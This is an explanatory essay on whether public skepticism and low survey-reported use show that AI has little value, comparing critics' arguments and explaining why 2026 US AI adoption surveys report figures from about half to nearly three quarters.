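# Does public skepticism about AI's usefulness show that it has little value? What surveys of AI use can and cannot tell us

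## What does the argument from public skepticism claim?

AI tools are products that people knowingly use for their artificial intelligence. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A person types or speaks a request, and a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, generates a reply. People use chatbots for tasks such as looking things up, drafting letters and writing software. Embedded AI is the same kind of model built into search engines, phones and office programs, where many people come across it without looking for it.

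OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and by September 2026 counted more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Serbian news report, *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). Pew Research found that Americans view AI mostly negatively even as they use it more than ever, as Landymore reports in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026). In a Wall Street Journal poll that the economist Paul Krugman cites in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026), only 28 percent wanted AI to move ahead at full speed.

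Many people also don't use AI tools, or try them and seldom go back. Some conclude from this that AI can't be worth much if so many people see no use in it, and that it surely isn't worth the money, electricity and upheaval that go into it.

### The argument and its mirror image

In bare form, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Many people do not use AI tools, or see little use in them.
2. People are good judges of what is useful to them.
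3. So AI has little value.
4. So the costs of AI are not justified.

None of the critics discussed below makes exactly this argument, and most would object to at least one of its steps. But parts of it appear throughout the debate, and its gaps are easier to see when it is stated plainly.

If people judge well what is useful to them, their indifference shows that today's AI tools are worth little *to them*. The claim that AI has little value is much broader, because it also covers the people who do use the tools and AI that nobody reaches through a chatbot, and it isn't limited to the present. Concluding that AI's costs are unjustified also requires a figure for those costs, because value alone doesn't determine whether a product is worth what it costs. A product of little value can still be worth having if it costs almost nothing.

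The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion: more than a billion people use AI tools, and people are good judges of what is useful to them, so AI has great value and its costs are justified. Anyone who trusts people's judgment when they avoid AI must also trust it when they use AI every week, so the shared premise is awkward for both sides.

The published versions of this mirror argument are also more careful. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, from December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton offered ChatGPT's user numbers, then 300 million a week, as one way to show that AI is "real", meaning a genuine innovation that could sustain a large, profitable industry. He also called AI dangerous, so he wasn't offering the numbers as proof that it does good. A stronger version starts from what people pay. In *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an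 April 2026 piece in the magazine The Argument, the writer reports paying $100 a month for Claude because it returns comfortably more than that in economic value, and claims that the overwhelming majority of paying customers are in the same position. One reader pointed to the gap in this argument by asking in the comments why anyone should care about that $100 if society as a whole pays far more than it gets back.

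Some critics of AI see some force in the mirror argument. Anil Dash, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, agrees with virtually every common critique of AI but reminds his fellow critics that individual people keep choosing to download these apps. He adds the large qualification that much of the adoption comes from "default bundling," in which the AI comes as part of something else.

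### What the critics argue

Gabriel Weinberg's *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (June 2026) is the published argument closest to the four steps. Weinberg runs DuckDuckGo, a search company that makes its AI features optional, as he mentions in the piece. He combines several surveys and usage studies to estimate that roughly a third of Americans actively use AI, a third use it occasionally, and a third never use it. From this he infers that many people don't yet find "enough individual value net of their concerns" to justify daily or even weekly use.

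Weinberg's claim is milder than "AI has little value". It concerns individuals, and he limits it to "right now", allowing that better products could make AI more useful to the average person and that regulation could ease the concerns. But the phrase "net of their concerns" covers both someone who tried a chatbot and found it useless and someone who found it handy but gave it up over what it might do to other people's jobs. Both count as non-users, though only the first person's decision is evidence about usefulness. Weinberg compares AI to meat, which some Americans embrace, some limit and some avoid, for reasons of health, cost, environment and ethics. Similarly, someone who gives up meat out of concern for animals hasn't found that it fails to nourish people.

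Weinberg's evidence for "skepticism in AI usefulness" has a similar problem. It comes from a Searchlight Institute survey that asked whether the overall impact of various technologies *on society* was positive or negative. AI scored a net +8 percent, compared with +68 for cell phones and +67 for the internet. But a person can think AI is bad for society and still find it very useful at work. Social media scored +7 in the same survey, which doesn't show that Americans have no use for it. Weinberg considers whether people might hold one view of AI's effect on society and act differently in their own lives. He thinks that isn't happening here, because so many people also hold back from using AI in practice. But those people include both kinds of non-user discussed earlier.

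In *Who Asked For This?* (April 2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, complains about products that nobody requested. He builds on an essay in The Verge by Elizabeth Lopatto, who argues that Silicon Valley used to find a need and fill it, and now invents a future and expects customers to go along. She groups AI, "to some extent", with the metaverse and clunky virtual-reality headsets, according to Newser's summary of her essay, *The People Giving Us AI Don't Know What We Actually Want* (2026). Newport thinks language models clearly have more potential than those earlier fads, and he calls what ordinary people do with a chatbot, mostly a wordier kind of web search, cool and even useful. But he guesses that AI currently does less good in ordinary people's lives than the iPod did in the early 2000s, while those same people have to listen to constant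 warnings of upheaval.

A commenter on Newport's essay replied that nobody had asked for the iPod either, and that the demand became apparent once it existed. Another answered that people had plainly wanted their whole music collection in a pocket, whatever the device. Both were guessing, but their exchange weakens "nobody asked for it" as an argument, because what people request beforehand is different from what they turn out to value. Newport's comparison depends on the latter.

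Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, is the harshest of the group. In an August 2025 piece, he argues that sellers have to show what a product is for and that customers have no duty to work it out. He also comes closest to concluding that AI has little value, saying outright that language models aren't that useful for doing things, but he doesn't infer this from low use. He accepts that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time and denies that this proves it is useful. He says that OpenAI hadn't told him what made a user "active", that half a million of its five million business customers came from a single deal with California State University, and that the press and people's bosses had pushed hundreds of millions to try something its own makers could hardly describe. So Zitron is mostly attacking the mirror argument, that wide use shows AI is valuable. His objection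 has some force, because the fact that an employer signed someone up tells us little about what the product is worth to that person.

Zitron's positive case rests on what the tools could do and what businesses got from them, and it has held up poorly. In 2025 he wrote that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps on their own, "don't work at all". By April 2026 the writer in The Argument was giving agents academic papers to reproduce and coding projects to put online. That writer also revisits Zitron's 2024 articles, which quoted many companies reporting no business effect from AI, and notes that about 30 percent of Fortune 500 companies now have contracts with a leading AI startup. Anyone who counts low use against a technology has to count later use in its favour. Zitron's question about cost still stands. He challenges readers to say seriously that brainstorming, search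 and the other uses are worth the infrastructure.

Molly White had weighed AI's benefits against its harms more carefully in April 2024, in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* She had dismissed chatbots as more or less useless after some poor early tests, but changed her mind after learning how to prompt them. Her first verdict was sincere, and she came to think it was wrong, which is slight evidence against the premise that people are good judges. She used the tools to proofread, to find words on the tip of her tongue and to write short scripts, one of which ran without changes. The tools are now far more capable than the sloppy intern she compared them to, but the structure of her argument hasn't dated in the same way. She accepts that they are useful but denies that this settles whether they are worth it, because so much of the burden falls on others. The tools consume electricity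 and water, rely on badly paid workers who label data and screen traumatic material, lose writers commissions, and are used to harass people with fabricated images. She concludes that the benefits seem small compared with these harms.

White's conclusion that the costs are not justified does not rely on the claim that AI has little value. She also warns other critics against calling AI useless, because readers who have benefited from the tools will stop listening.

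Krugman reasons in the other direction. He starts with the public's dislike of AI and looks for causes, one of which, he concludes, is that hardly any of AI's benefits reach regular Americans. The dislike would be decent evidence of this if it had no other cause, but he lists others, including the industry's own warnings of mass unemployment and human extinction, and Donald Trump's enthusiasm for the technology. His evidence that the benefits are missing concerns jobs and construction: data centers employ few people, and most of the computing hardware is imported. It is not evidence about how much someone benefits from asking a chatbot about a rash or a tax form.

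### Four questions that the argument treats as one

Much of the trouble so far comes from sliding between questions that have separate answers:

- Do people use AI tools?
- Do people think the tools help them?
- Do people think AI is good for society?
- Is AI good for society?

Some people answer yes to one of these questions and no to the next. A reader of Newport's essay described a new policy at work that began by calling AI "not optional", without saying what it was for. That reader may well be counted as a user in the statistics and still think the tool doesn't help with the job. White used AI and thought it helped her, but she also thought it was doing harm on balance. The same split appears in whole samples. Gruber (2026) quotes the journalist Nilay Patel on an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse favourability rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, even though nearly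 two thirds of respondents said they had used ChatGPT or Copilot in the previous month.

The premise that people judge well what is useful to them supports, at best, the step from the second question to a fact about their own lives. It doesn't support the step from the third question to the fourth. A person knows whether a chatbot sorted out their spreadsheet, but they can't see in the same way how AI affects the electricity grid in another state or how fast a laboratory finds a drug. When a pollster asks about society, they have to estimate, as they would about trade policy. Weinberg quotes a survey write-up, also from The Argument, which says that the public's skepticism can't be dismissed as ill-informed when so many people use AI daily. That is fair for skepticism about chatbots, but using a chatbot every day doesn't show a person what AI is doing elsewhere.

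### Private value and social value

Economists have separate terms for these things. Suppose a man buys a leaf blower for $100 but would have paid up to $180. The $180 is its private value, which is what the product is worth to the person who uses it. The $80 difference is his consumer surplus. The shop and the manufacturer spent a total of $70 making and selling the leaf blower, so their producers' surplus is $30.

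Then he switches it on. Ten neighbours can hear it, and each would gladly have paid $15 for quiet. That $150 is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the purchase or use. There is a pleasant externality as well, since passers-by get a clear pavement, worth perhaps $20 to them in all. Social value is everything added up: users' surplus plus producers' surplus plus external benefits, minus external costs. With $v$ for private value, $p$ for the price, $c$ for the sellers' costs, $B$ for external benefits and $E$ for external costs,

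$$\text{social value} = (v - p) + (p - c) + B - E = v - c + B - E$$

which here comes to 180 − 70 + 20 − 150, or minus $20. The owner is delighted, the shop made money, and the neighbourhood as a whole is slightly worse off. Move him to a street where only three neighbours can hear, and the external cost drops to $45 and the total rises to plus $85. Nothing about the machine, or about his opinion of it, has changed.

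The price cancels out of the sum because the seller gains what the buyer pays. A purchase still shows that the buyer expected $v$ to be at least $p$. This part of The Argument's case about paying $100 a month for Claude is sound, and it concerns $v$. Use of a free product shows only that the person thought it worth the time and effort. Weinberg's claim about occasional users also concerns $v$, though he mixes in some of their worries about $E$. Zitron's question about infrastructure is largely about $c$, and White's objection is mainly about $E$.

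Households on the street that own no leaf blower add nothing to $v$, but they still contribute to the sum through $B$ and $E$. Asking them whether they have any use for a leaf blower would not reveal how much they gain from the clear pavement or lose to the noise.

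## How many people use AI tools, and why do surveys disagree?

The argument from public skepticism starts with the number of people who don't use AI tools, but estimates of that number vary widely. An adoption rate is the share of a defined population that counts as users under a particular survey question. Published rates for American adults in 2026 ranged from about half to nearly three quarters.

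The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lower figures, with 49 percent of adults using chatbots in February and 24 percent using them daily. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey to track generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Use among adults under 65 rose from 56 percent in late 2025 to 62 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults in summer 2026 had used at least one major AI tool. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 27 percent had never used one. Two polls asked about the past week. Ipsos (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI,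 found that 50 percent had used an AI service, while SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) gives 65 percent.

| Source | Question | Population and dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" | Adults, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119; probability-based panel | 49% yes; 24% daily |
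| Ipsos (with Epoch AI) | "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" | Adults, 3–6 March 2026 | 2,021; probability-based panel | 50% at least one |
| Quinnipiac University | Whether people "have used AI tools" for any of eight activities | Adults, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397; random phone numbers, live interviewers | 27% never |
| Bick and colleagues | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a matching question about use outside the job | Ages 18–64, every quarter | Online, nationally representative | 55.9% in late 2025; 61.8% in spring 2026 |
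| SSRS | Use of an AI platform in the past week | Adults, 14–18 May 2026 | About 1,000; SSRS Opinion Panel | 65% |
| Rutgers University | Use of at least one major AI tool, ever | Adults, 5 July–1 August 2026 | 5,154; opt-in, with quotas | 72% ever; 27% daily |

Sampling error explains little of this spread. The margin of error is 1.6 points for Pew, 2.2 for Ipsos and 3.3 for Quinnipiac. The polls could all be right, because they asked different people different questions, in months when use was rising. Weinberg's estimate that a third of Americans never use AI falls between Quinnipiac's 27 percent and Pew's 51 percent, and it's hard to say whether he is right without deciding what "use" means.

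### Which products count

In a single week, Pew asked the same 5,119 people two questions about how often they use AI. Twenty-four percent reported using chatbots at least daily, while 51 percent said they "interact with" AI about once a day or more. So the share of the country counted as daily AI users was about a quarter or about half, depending on the question.

When a survey asks about "AI," respondents decide for themselves what that means. Gottfried and colleagues also asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, but 8 percent named robots or science fiction, 7 percent named images and videos, and 3 percent named search engines. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* warns that respondents may differ on what counts as using AI and may not notice when they are using it. In that survey, from June 2025, 57 percent reported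 using generative AI for at least one personal purpose. That is 8 points above Pew's chatbot figure from eight months later, even though use grew in the meantime. One likely reason is that 74 percent of the Brookings users mentioned internet searches or web browsing, which some people may take to include reading an AI summary above their search results.

Even a survey that names specific products can count people who never deliberately opened one. Ipsos listed ten services, and 21 percent of adults ticked Google Gemini. Ipsos then asked those users how they had reached it, allowing more than one answer. Only 39 percent had gone to Gemini's website or app and typed in a question, which works out to about 8 percent of adults. Another 47 percent had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of ordinary Google results, and 32 percent had used Gemini inside another Google product, such as Gmail.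 Among Meta AI users, only 21 percent had gone to its own site or app, while 55 percent had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger.

The default bundling that Anil Dash warned about also affects growth figures. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports that, in SSRS's polling, Gemini's weekly use rose from 25 percent of adults in February to 38 percent in May, while ChatGPT's rose from 36 to 43 percent. Gemini's 13-point gain could come from people who sought it out, people who came across it in a Google product, or people who had only just learned the name of the tool above their search results.

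### People who use AI without noticing

The extreme case is AI built into other products, where people don't recognise it. In late 2024 the polling firm Gallup and its partner Telescope found that about 99 percent of Americans used at least one product with AI features each week, such as a navigation app or virtual assistant, according to Brookings. Only 36 percent realised that these products used AI. The 99 percent figure measures how far AI had spread through everyday software, but it isn't evidence that people find AI useful, since most didn't know they were using it.

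Search summaries are easier to notice, because search engines usually label them. In February 2026, 60 percent of adults told Pew that they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30 percent said they didn't, and 10 percent weren't sure. In August, Pew asked how often people come across them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent saw them at least sometimes, and that 59 percent saw them often or extremely often, up from 45 percent a year earlier. Eddy points out that the summaries may have become more common, people may have got better at noticing them, or both. Part of the gap between 60 and 77 percent is probably due to the wording of the questions, because people can come across summaries without reading them.

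Before asking thermostat owners whether their thermostats used AI, Pew told them that some models, including certain Google Nest thermostats, use it to learn a home's heating and cooling patterns. Without that explanation, many owners would have had little basis for answering. Thirteen percent said yes and 4 percent weren't sure.

Advice drafted for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, is that surveys should ask only about conscious use of AI. That makes sense because surveys can only collect what people know about themselves. It also fits the premise that people are good judges of what is useful to them, since nobody can judge a tool they don't know they are using. But such a survey misses part of AI's private value. For example, a driver whose navigation app steers her around a traffic jam gets home earlier even if she doesn't know the app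 uses AI.

### Ever, currently and last week

Quinnipiac, Rutgers and the Searchlight Institute all measured ever use, which means having tried a tool at least once. Searchlight found that 58 percent of people had used or tried AI. The ever-use rate can hardly fall, even if many people stop using AI, because someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back still counts as a user.

The share of people who currently use AI can fall, but what counts as current use depends on the period the question specifies. Pew's wording, "Do you ever use", specifies no period, so someone who last opened a chatbot four months ago could reasonably answer yes or no. Brookings cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 56 percent of adults used AI tools but only 28 percent did so at least once a week.

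Fewer workers count as AI users when a survey covers a shorter period. In March 2026, about 55 percent of American workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of those workers, 24 percent had used it every day in the previous week and another 46 percent on at least one day, as Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports. The remaining 30 percent apparently hadn't used it that week. These figures imply that about 39 percent of all workers had used AI at work in the previous week and about 13 percent had used it every day. In a February Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, half used AI in their jobs at some point in the year, but only 28 percent did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial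 intelligence at work*.

Pew's and Ipsos's estimates of daily use differ by a factor of three. In February, 24 percent of adults told Pew that they used chatbots about once a day or more. Two weeks later, Ipsos found that 16 percent of its past-week users, or 8 percent of all adults, had used AI on six or seven days. If anything, Ipsos's figure should have been higher than Pew's, because Ipsos also counted people who had only seen a search summary as users.

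But the two pollsters asked different questions. Pew asked "about how often" people use a chatbot, which invites them to describe a habit. Ipsos asked them to count their days of use in one particular week. An office worker who uses Copilot from Monday to Friday would probably tell Pew "about once a day", but Ipsos would put the same person in its group for two to five days. Some people also misremember how often they use AI, which usage records can help reveal.

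Survey results also depend on the month, because AI use grew quickly in 2026. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that near-daily use in the Epoch AI and Ipsos polling rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. Growth may also explain most of the gap between Ipsos's March poll and SSRS's May poll of past-week use. PPC Land reports that SSRS's weekly users increased by 36 million between February and May, equal to about 13 percent of American adults. SSRS's February figure must therefore have been about 52 percent, close to the 50 percent that Ipsos found in early March.

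### Lists, scales and yes-or-no answers

People remember more of their AI use when pollsters ask about a list of tasks. The Census Bureau's 55 percent came from asking workers about 11 tasks, including writing, coding, generating ideas and searching for technical help. In the same month, Quinnipiac asked employed adults, "Are you using AI to help you do your job, or not?" and 32 percent said yes. Some of that gap is the difference between having used AI and using it now, but the Census figure for use in the past week, 39 percent, is still higher than Quinnipiac's. Someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up one email may not think of that as AI helping with their job until asked about writing.

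Splitting one question into two has a similar effect. Bick and colleagues ask employed people separately about use at work and use elsewhere, and count anyone who says yes to either. In the second quarter of 2026, 54.8 percent used generative AI outside work, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026). The total was 61.8 percent, so 7 percent of employed people used it only at work. Some of them might have forgotten about their office software if the survey had asked a single question about "using AI".

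Lists can also produce errors because a person in a hurry can tick a service they have never used. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) includes a fictitious AI service to check for this. Its October wave surveyed 2,015 adults.

Quinnipiac's interviewers read out eight activities, from researching a topic to companionship, but never asked people whether they had avoided AI altogether. 27 percent volunteered that they had never used AI tools, and another 4 percent gave no usable answer. About 69 percent is therefore a safer estimate of the share of Americans who have used AI than 73 percent, which assumes that everyone in that 4 percent has used it.

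The answers a survey offers can affect its results more than the question it asks. In February, Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever get news from chatbots, and those who said yes made up 13 percent of all adults. In August, Pew asked how often people get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 3 percent did so often, 12 percent sometimes and 20 percent rarely. That adds up to 35 percent, nearly three times the February figure. Growth can't be the main reason, because the frequency question had already produced 25 percent in 2025, before Pew asked the yes-or-no version.

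People who rarely do something seem to answer "no" when the only choices are yes and no, but "rarely" when that is an option. If the same applies to chatbot use in general, some of the 51 percent who told Pew they don't use chatbots do use them now and then. I'd be careful about estimating how many, since "news" is vaguer than "chatbot" and many people may be unsure whether they got any news.

### Filter questions and a broken trend line

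A filter question decides who gets the next question, and removing one can affect the trend a survey reports. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) charts a rise from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, but Pew removed a filter question between those two surveys, and a footnote explains that the questions differed.

In August 2024, Pew asked people how much they had heard about chatbots before asking whether they had used them. The 28 percent who had heard nothing skipped the question about use, and Pew counted them as non-users when it calculated the rate for all adults. Pew asked the rest a question that began "Have you ever used". In February 2026, Pew put the question to everyone and changed the opening to "Do you ever use".

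These two changes affect the measured rate in opposite ways. Dropping the filter can only add users, such as people who talk to Meta AI in WhatsApp but don't know the word "chatbot". If a tenth of the 28 percent were like that in 2024, the rate without a filter would have been about 36 percent instead of 33, and the rise to 49 would have been 13 points instead of 16. The new opening removes people who tried a chatbot and stopped. If they made up 10 percent of adults in 2026, the old wording would have produced 59 percent, and the rise would have been 26 points.

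So Pew's chart shows that use went up, but not by how much. The Real-Time Population Survey provides a rough check. Over the same period, from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, the rate of use it found among adults under 65 rose 13 points, from 44.6 to 57.9 percent.

Filters cause more trouble when a pollster reports results only for the people who passed. In 2024, 72 percent of adults had heard at least a little about chatbots, and the 33 percent of all adults who had used one, according to Pew, made up 46 percent of that group. Comparing that 46 percent with the 49 percent of all adults in 2026 would wrongly suggest that chatbot use had barely grown in 18 months. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* reports a figure of this kind, covering only people who had said they were familiar with AI tools. That figure will be higher than a rate for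 all adults because it leaves out those least likely to be users.

Some survey filters introduce little error. For example, Pew didn't ask people without internet access whether they get news from chatbots and recorded their answer as "never", which is almost certainly right.

### Which people, and how pollsters find them

Bick and colleagues cover ages 18 to 64, while Pew includes everyone over 18. That sounds like a detail, but roughly three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that they never use chatbots. People of that age make up about 23 percent of adults. If a quarter of them use chatbots, the rate $x$ among younger adults has to satisfy

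$$0.23 \times 25 + 0.77 \times x = 49$$

which gives about 56 percent. Bick and colleagues found 55.9 percent in late 2025 and 57.9 percent in early 2026. The age range by itself is enough to close the gap between these two surveys, although the match is partly luck, since one asked about chatbots and the other about generative AI.

Some surveys measure AI use by household rather than by person. The U.S. Census Bureau collected data from about 30,000 households in June 2025, according to its *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* first says the results showed that 57 percent of Americans had used AI tools, but later explains that 57 percent reported that *someone in their household* had used AI in the past two months. If every household consisted of two adults who took up AI independently of each other,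 57 percent of households would include a user when only 34 percent of individuals used it. Real couples tend to resemble each other, so the individual rate was probably higher than 34 percent, but it could still be well below 57 percent.

Pollsters also differ in how they find people. A probability-based panel starts from a random sample, so nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew mails letters to random addresses from the Postal Service's list and invites the adult with the next birthday. It interviews some members by telephone (189 in February 2026), so the panel isn't limited to people who answer online. Ipsos's panel also starts from random addresses, which reduces the bias from people selecting themselves (Epoch AI, 2026).

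Most of the people Pew selects at random don't take part. Only 12 percent of those it approached answered its recruitment surveys. Of those it invited to join its survey panel, 74 percent did, and 40 percent of those who joined were still active by February. Of the members Pew sampled for the AI survey, 87 percent responded. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 3 percent. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, how often people use the internet and much else, but weighting can't fully correct for whatever makes someone stay on a panel.

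Opt-in panels are made up of volunteers, which is a bigger concern when the survey is about technology. Rutgers used an online company, PureSpectrum, and set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Quotas can ensure the right number of 70-year-old women, but the ones who volunteer for online surveys are probably more comfortable with computers than those who don't. Rutgers tried to correct for this by also weighting on internet use.

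Epoch AI's polling gives a rough indication of how much the source of a sample matters. *Polling on AI usage* (2025) reports that 3,382 of 5,660 respondents (60 percent) had used an AI service in the past week, based on an online survey Epoch AI ran with Blue Rose Research in late 2025. The figure was 50 percent in the probability-based panel three months later, when use should have been higher. The comparison is rough because the 60 percent is a raw count and the pollster designed the survey to represent registered voters.

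Rutgers found that 27 percent of adults use AI every day, close to the 24 percent Pew found five months earlier. Most of the 23-point gap between their headline figures must therefore come from people who use AI occasionally or who have tried it and stopped.

### The same hundred adults

An imaginary town of 100 adults shows how much definitions alone can change a survey's result. Everyone in the town answers the survey, and does so accurately.

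| What they do | Adults | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots daily | 24 | 24 |
| Use chatbots less often | 25 | 49 |
| Tried a chatbot and stopped | 12 | 61 |
| Only read AI search summaries | 11 | 72 |
| None of these | 28 | 100 |

A pollster who asks people in the town about daily use reports 24 percent. One who asks "Do you use chatbots?" reports 49 percent, and one who asks "Have you ever used a chatbot?" reports 61 percent. Counting search summaries as AI brings the figure to 72 percent. A skeptic and an enthusiast could therefore both write truthfully that three quarters of the town don't use AI daily and that nearly three quarters use it.

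Suppose that 20 of the 28 people in the last row have never heard of chatbots. A pollster who excludes them and asks the other 80 about current use finds 49 users, or 61 percent. The ever-use figure for the whole town is also 61 percent, but the two figures describe different sets of people.

The 12 people who tried a chatbot and stopped are especially useful for testing the argument from skepticism, because they have some experience of the product and decided against it. Their stopping doesn't show whether they found it useless or objected to it on other grounds. A single adoption rate doesn't show how many such people there are, so a pollster has to ask the same people whether they have ever used a chatbot and whether they use one now, then subtract the second count from the first. The 11 who only read search summaries are nearly the opposite case, since they may benefit from AI every day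 without having chosen it.

### Outside the United States

Comparisons between countries run into all of these problems at once. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI tools in 2025. Bick and colleagues found that 52 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used them in the second quarter of that year. Americans were probably ahead, but the real lead was likely smaller than the 18 or 19 points between these figures, because the European one includes people aged 65 to 74.

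Global figures tend to cover workers. *Stanford AI Index 2026, LLM-assisted survey analysis, and AI adoption* (2026), a blog post on Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that 58 percent of employees worldwide used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly in 2025. The share was above 80 percent in several emerging economies, including India, China, Nigeria and Egypt. These figures don't show how much of the whole population uses AI. In countries where many adults farm, trade informally or have no internet connection, employees who answer a survey about technology are unusually well connected. OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users is only about 15 percent of the world's population.

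## How do survey answers compare with usage records and business surveys?

Nearly all of these adoption rates are based on what people tell pollsters, and some people hide their AI use or misremember it. Researchers can check the answers against usage records, the data that devices, browsers and providers collect about what people do. They can also survey businesses instead of individuals. For about two years, 5 to 7 percent of firms reported using AI in the main US business survey, while 35 to 40 percent of workers reported using it in surveys of workers, so at least one of the two sets of figures looked badly wrong.

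### Students who say everyone else uses AI

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that make the respondent look good. It is likely at universities, where some lecturers encourage students to use chatbots and others threaten to punish them for it. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) looked for the bias among 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago by asking about their peers' AI use as well as their own, a method called indirect questioning. About 60 percent of the students said that they used AI, but their answers put the figure for their peers at about 90 percent. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas reports that the most common answer students gave about their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer about their peers was four to five days.

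The method relies on people who are embarrassed to admit using AI being willing to say that their friends use it. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, each student surveyed is also someone else's peer, so students' answers about themselves and about their peers should match on average. This holds only if students know whether their peers use AI.

The same pair of answers could come from different true rates of AI use. If the true rate was 90 percent, a third of the students who used AI hid it. If it was 60 percent, nobody hid anything and the students overestimated their peers' use by 30 points. If it was 75 percent, some students hid their use and the students also overestimated their peers' use.

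Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90 percent, but notes that he has no usage records to check this against. He has seen ChatGPT open on laptops throughout his classroom. The researchers also described the gap to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most of the explanations concerned shame, since admitting to AI use would mean admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work. One student mentioned the fear of expulsion. These explanations are weaker evidence than they look because they are students' theories about other students. Anyone who overestimates how many classmates use AI could also overestimate how many lie about it.

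One of the 98 offered the opposite explanation, that a small group relies on chatbots and makes everyone else think most students do. The Hechinger Report points to a parallel in public health research, which has found that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs or have casual sex. AI use is similarly easy to overestimate because a laptop with ChatGPT on the screen is more noticeable than a student working without it.

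The question's wording may also have inflated the 30-point gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90 percent of students believed that *the average student* on campus uses AI. If 60 percent of students use AI, then the average student is a user, and students who were all honest and well informed would all answer yes. On that reading, the 90 percent is the share of students who think AI use is typical, not an estimate of how many students use it. The answers about days per week also differ widely, and this problem affects them less because they compare amounts. So students were probably hiding some of their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both, but the 30-point gap is a poor measure of how much.

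A list experiment measures sensitive behavior without relying on guesses about peers. Half the respondents see a list of, say, four harmless activities and report only *how many* they have done. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive fifth item. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 percent of people have done the fifth thing, and no individual has had to admit it. Nguyen and Goto (2024) used this method in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found that Vietnamese undergraduates concealed cheating with AI when asked directly. That supports the hidden-use explanation, although cheating is more shameful than using a chatbot. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods of this kind sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

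Adding 30 points, or any fixed number, to the national adoption rates would be a mistake, because Pew respondents who aren't students have no honour code to worry about. Surveys can also overstate use. Imas expects people to exaggerate their use in workplaces where the boss wants everyone to use AI. The Chicago figures are also old, since the students answered in the winter of 2024–25. In spring 2026, Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher surveyed students at an unnamed university, and 84 percent said they used generative AI at least weekly, according to the blog post *Research paper* (2026). Students may have started using AI more or become more willing to admit it, or the two universities may differ.

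Some people who say in surveys that they don't use AI do use it, and presumably get something out of it. Dislike of AI and low reported use also aren't independent evidence that AI has little value, because if people disapprove of AI, some users will keep quiet about using it, which lowers the measured adoption rate.

### Misremembered use

People can misreport their AI use even when they have nothing to hide. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft in the Netherlands, compared 24 people's survey answers with the exported chat histories of 24 donors. The amounts of use were similar. Minutes per session and activity on a typical day overlapped, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained. The survey answers and histories differed much more on what people typed. Short paragraphs were 54 percentage points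 more common as the typical prompt in the survey than in the histories, which contained far more one-line prompts. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey.

To protect participants' privacy, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their own history, so the comparison is between groups. The groups' averages could match even if every survey answer were wrong, as long as the overestimates and underestimates balanced. Each group had 24 people, most of them young, so the match in amounts is at best mildly reassuring about the accuracy of the answers.

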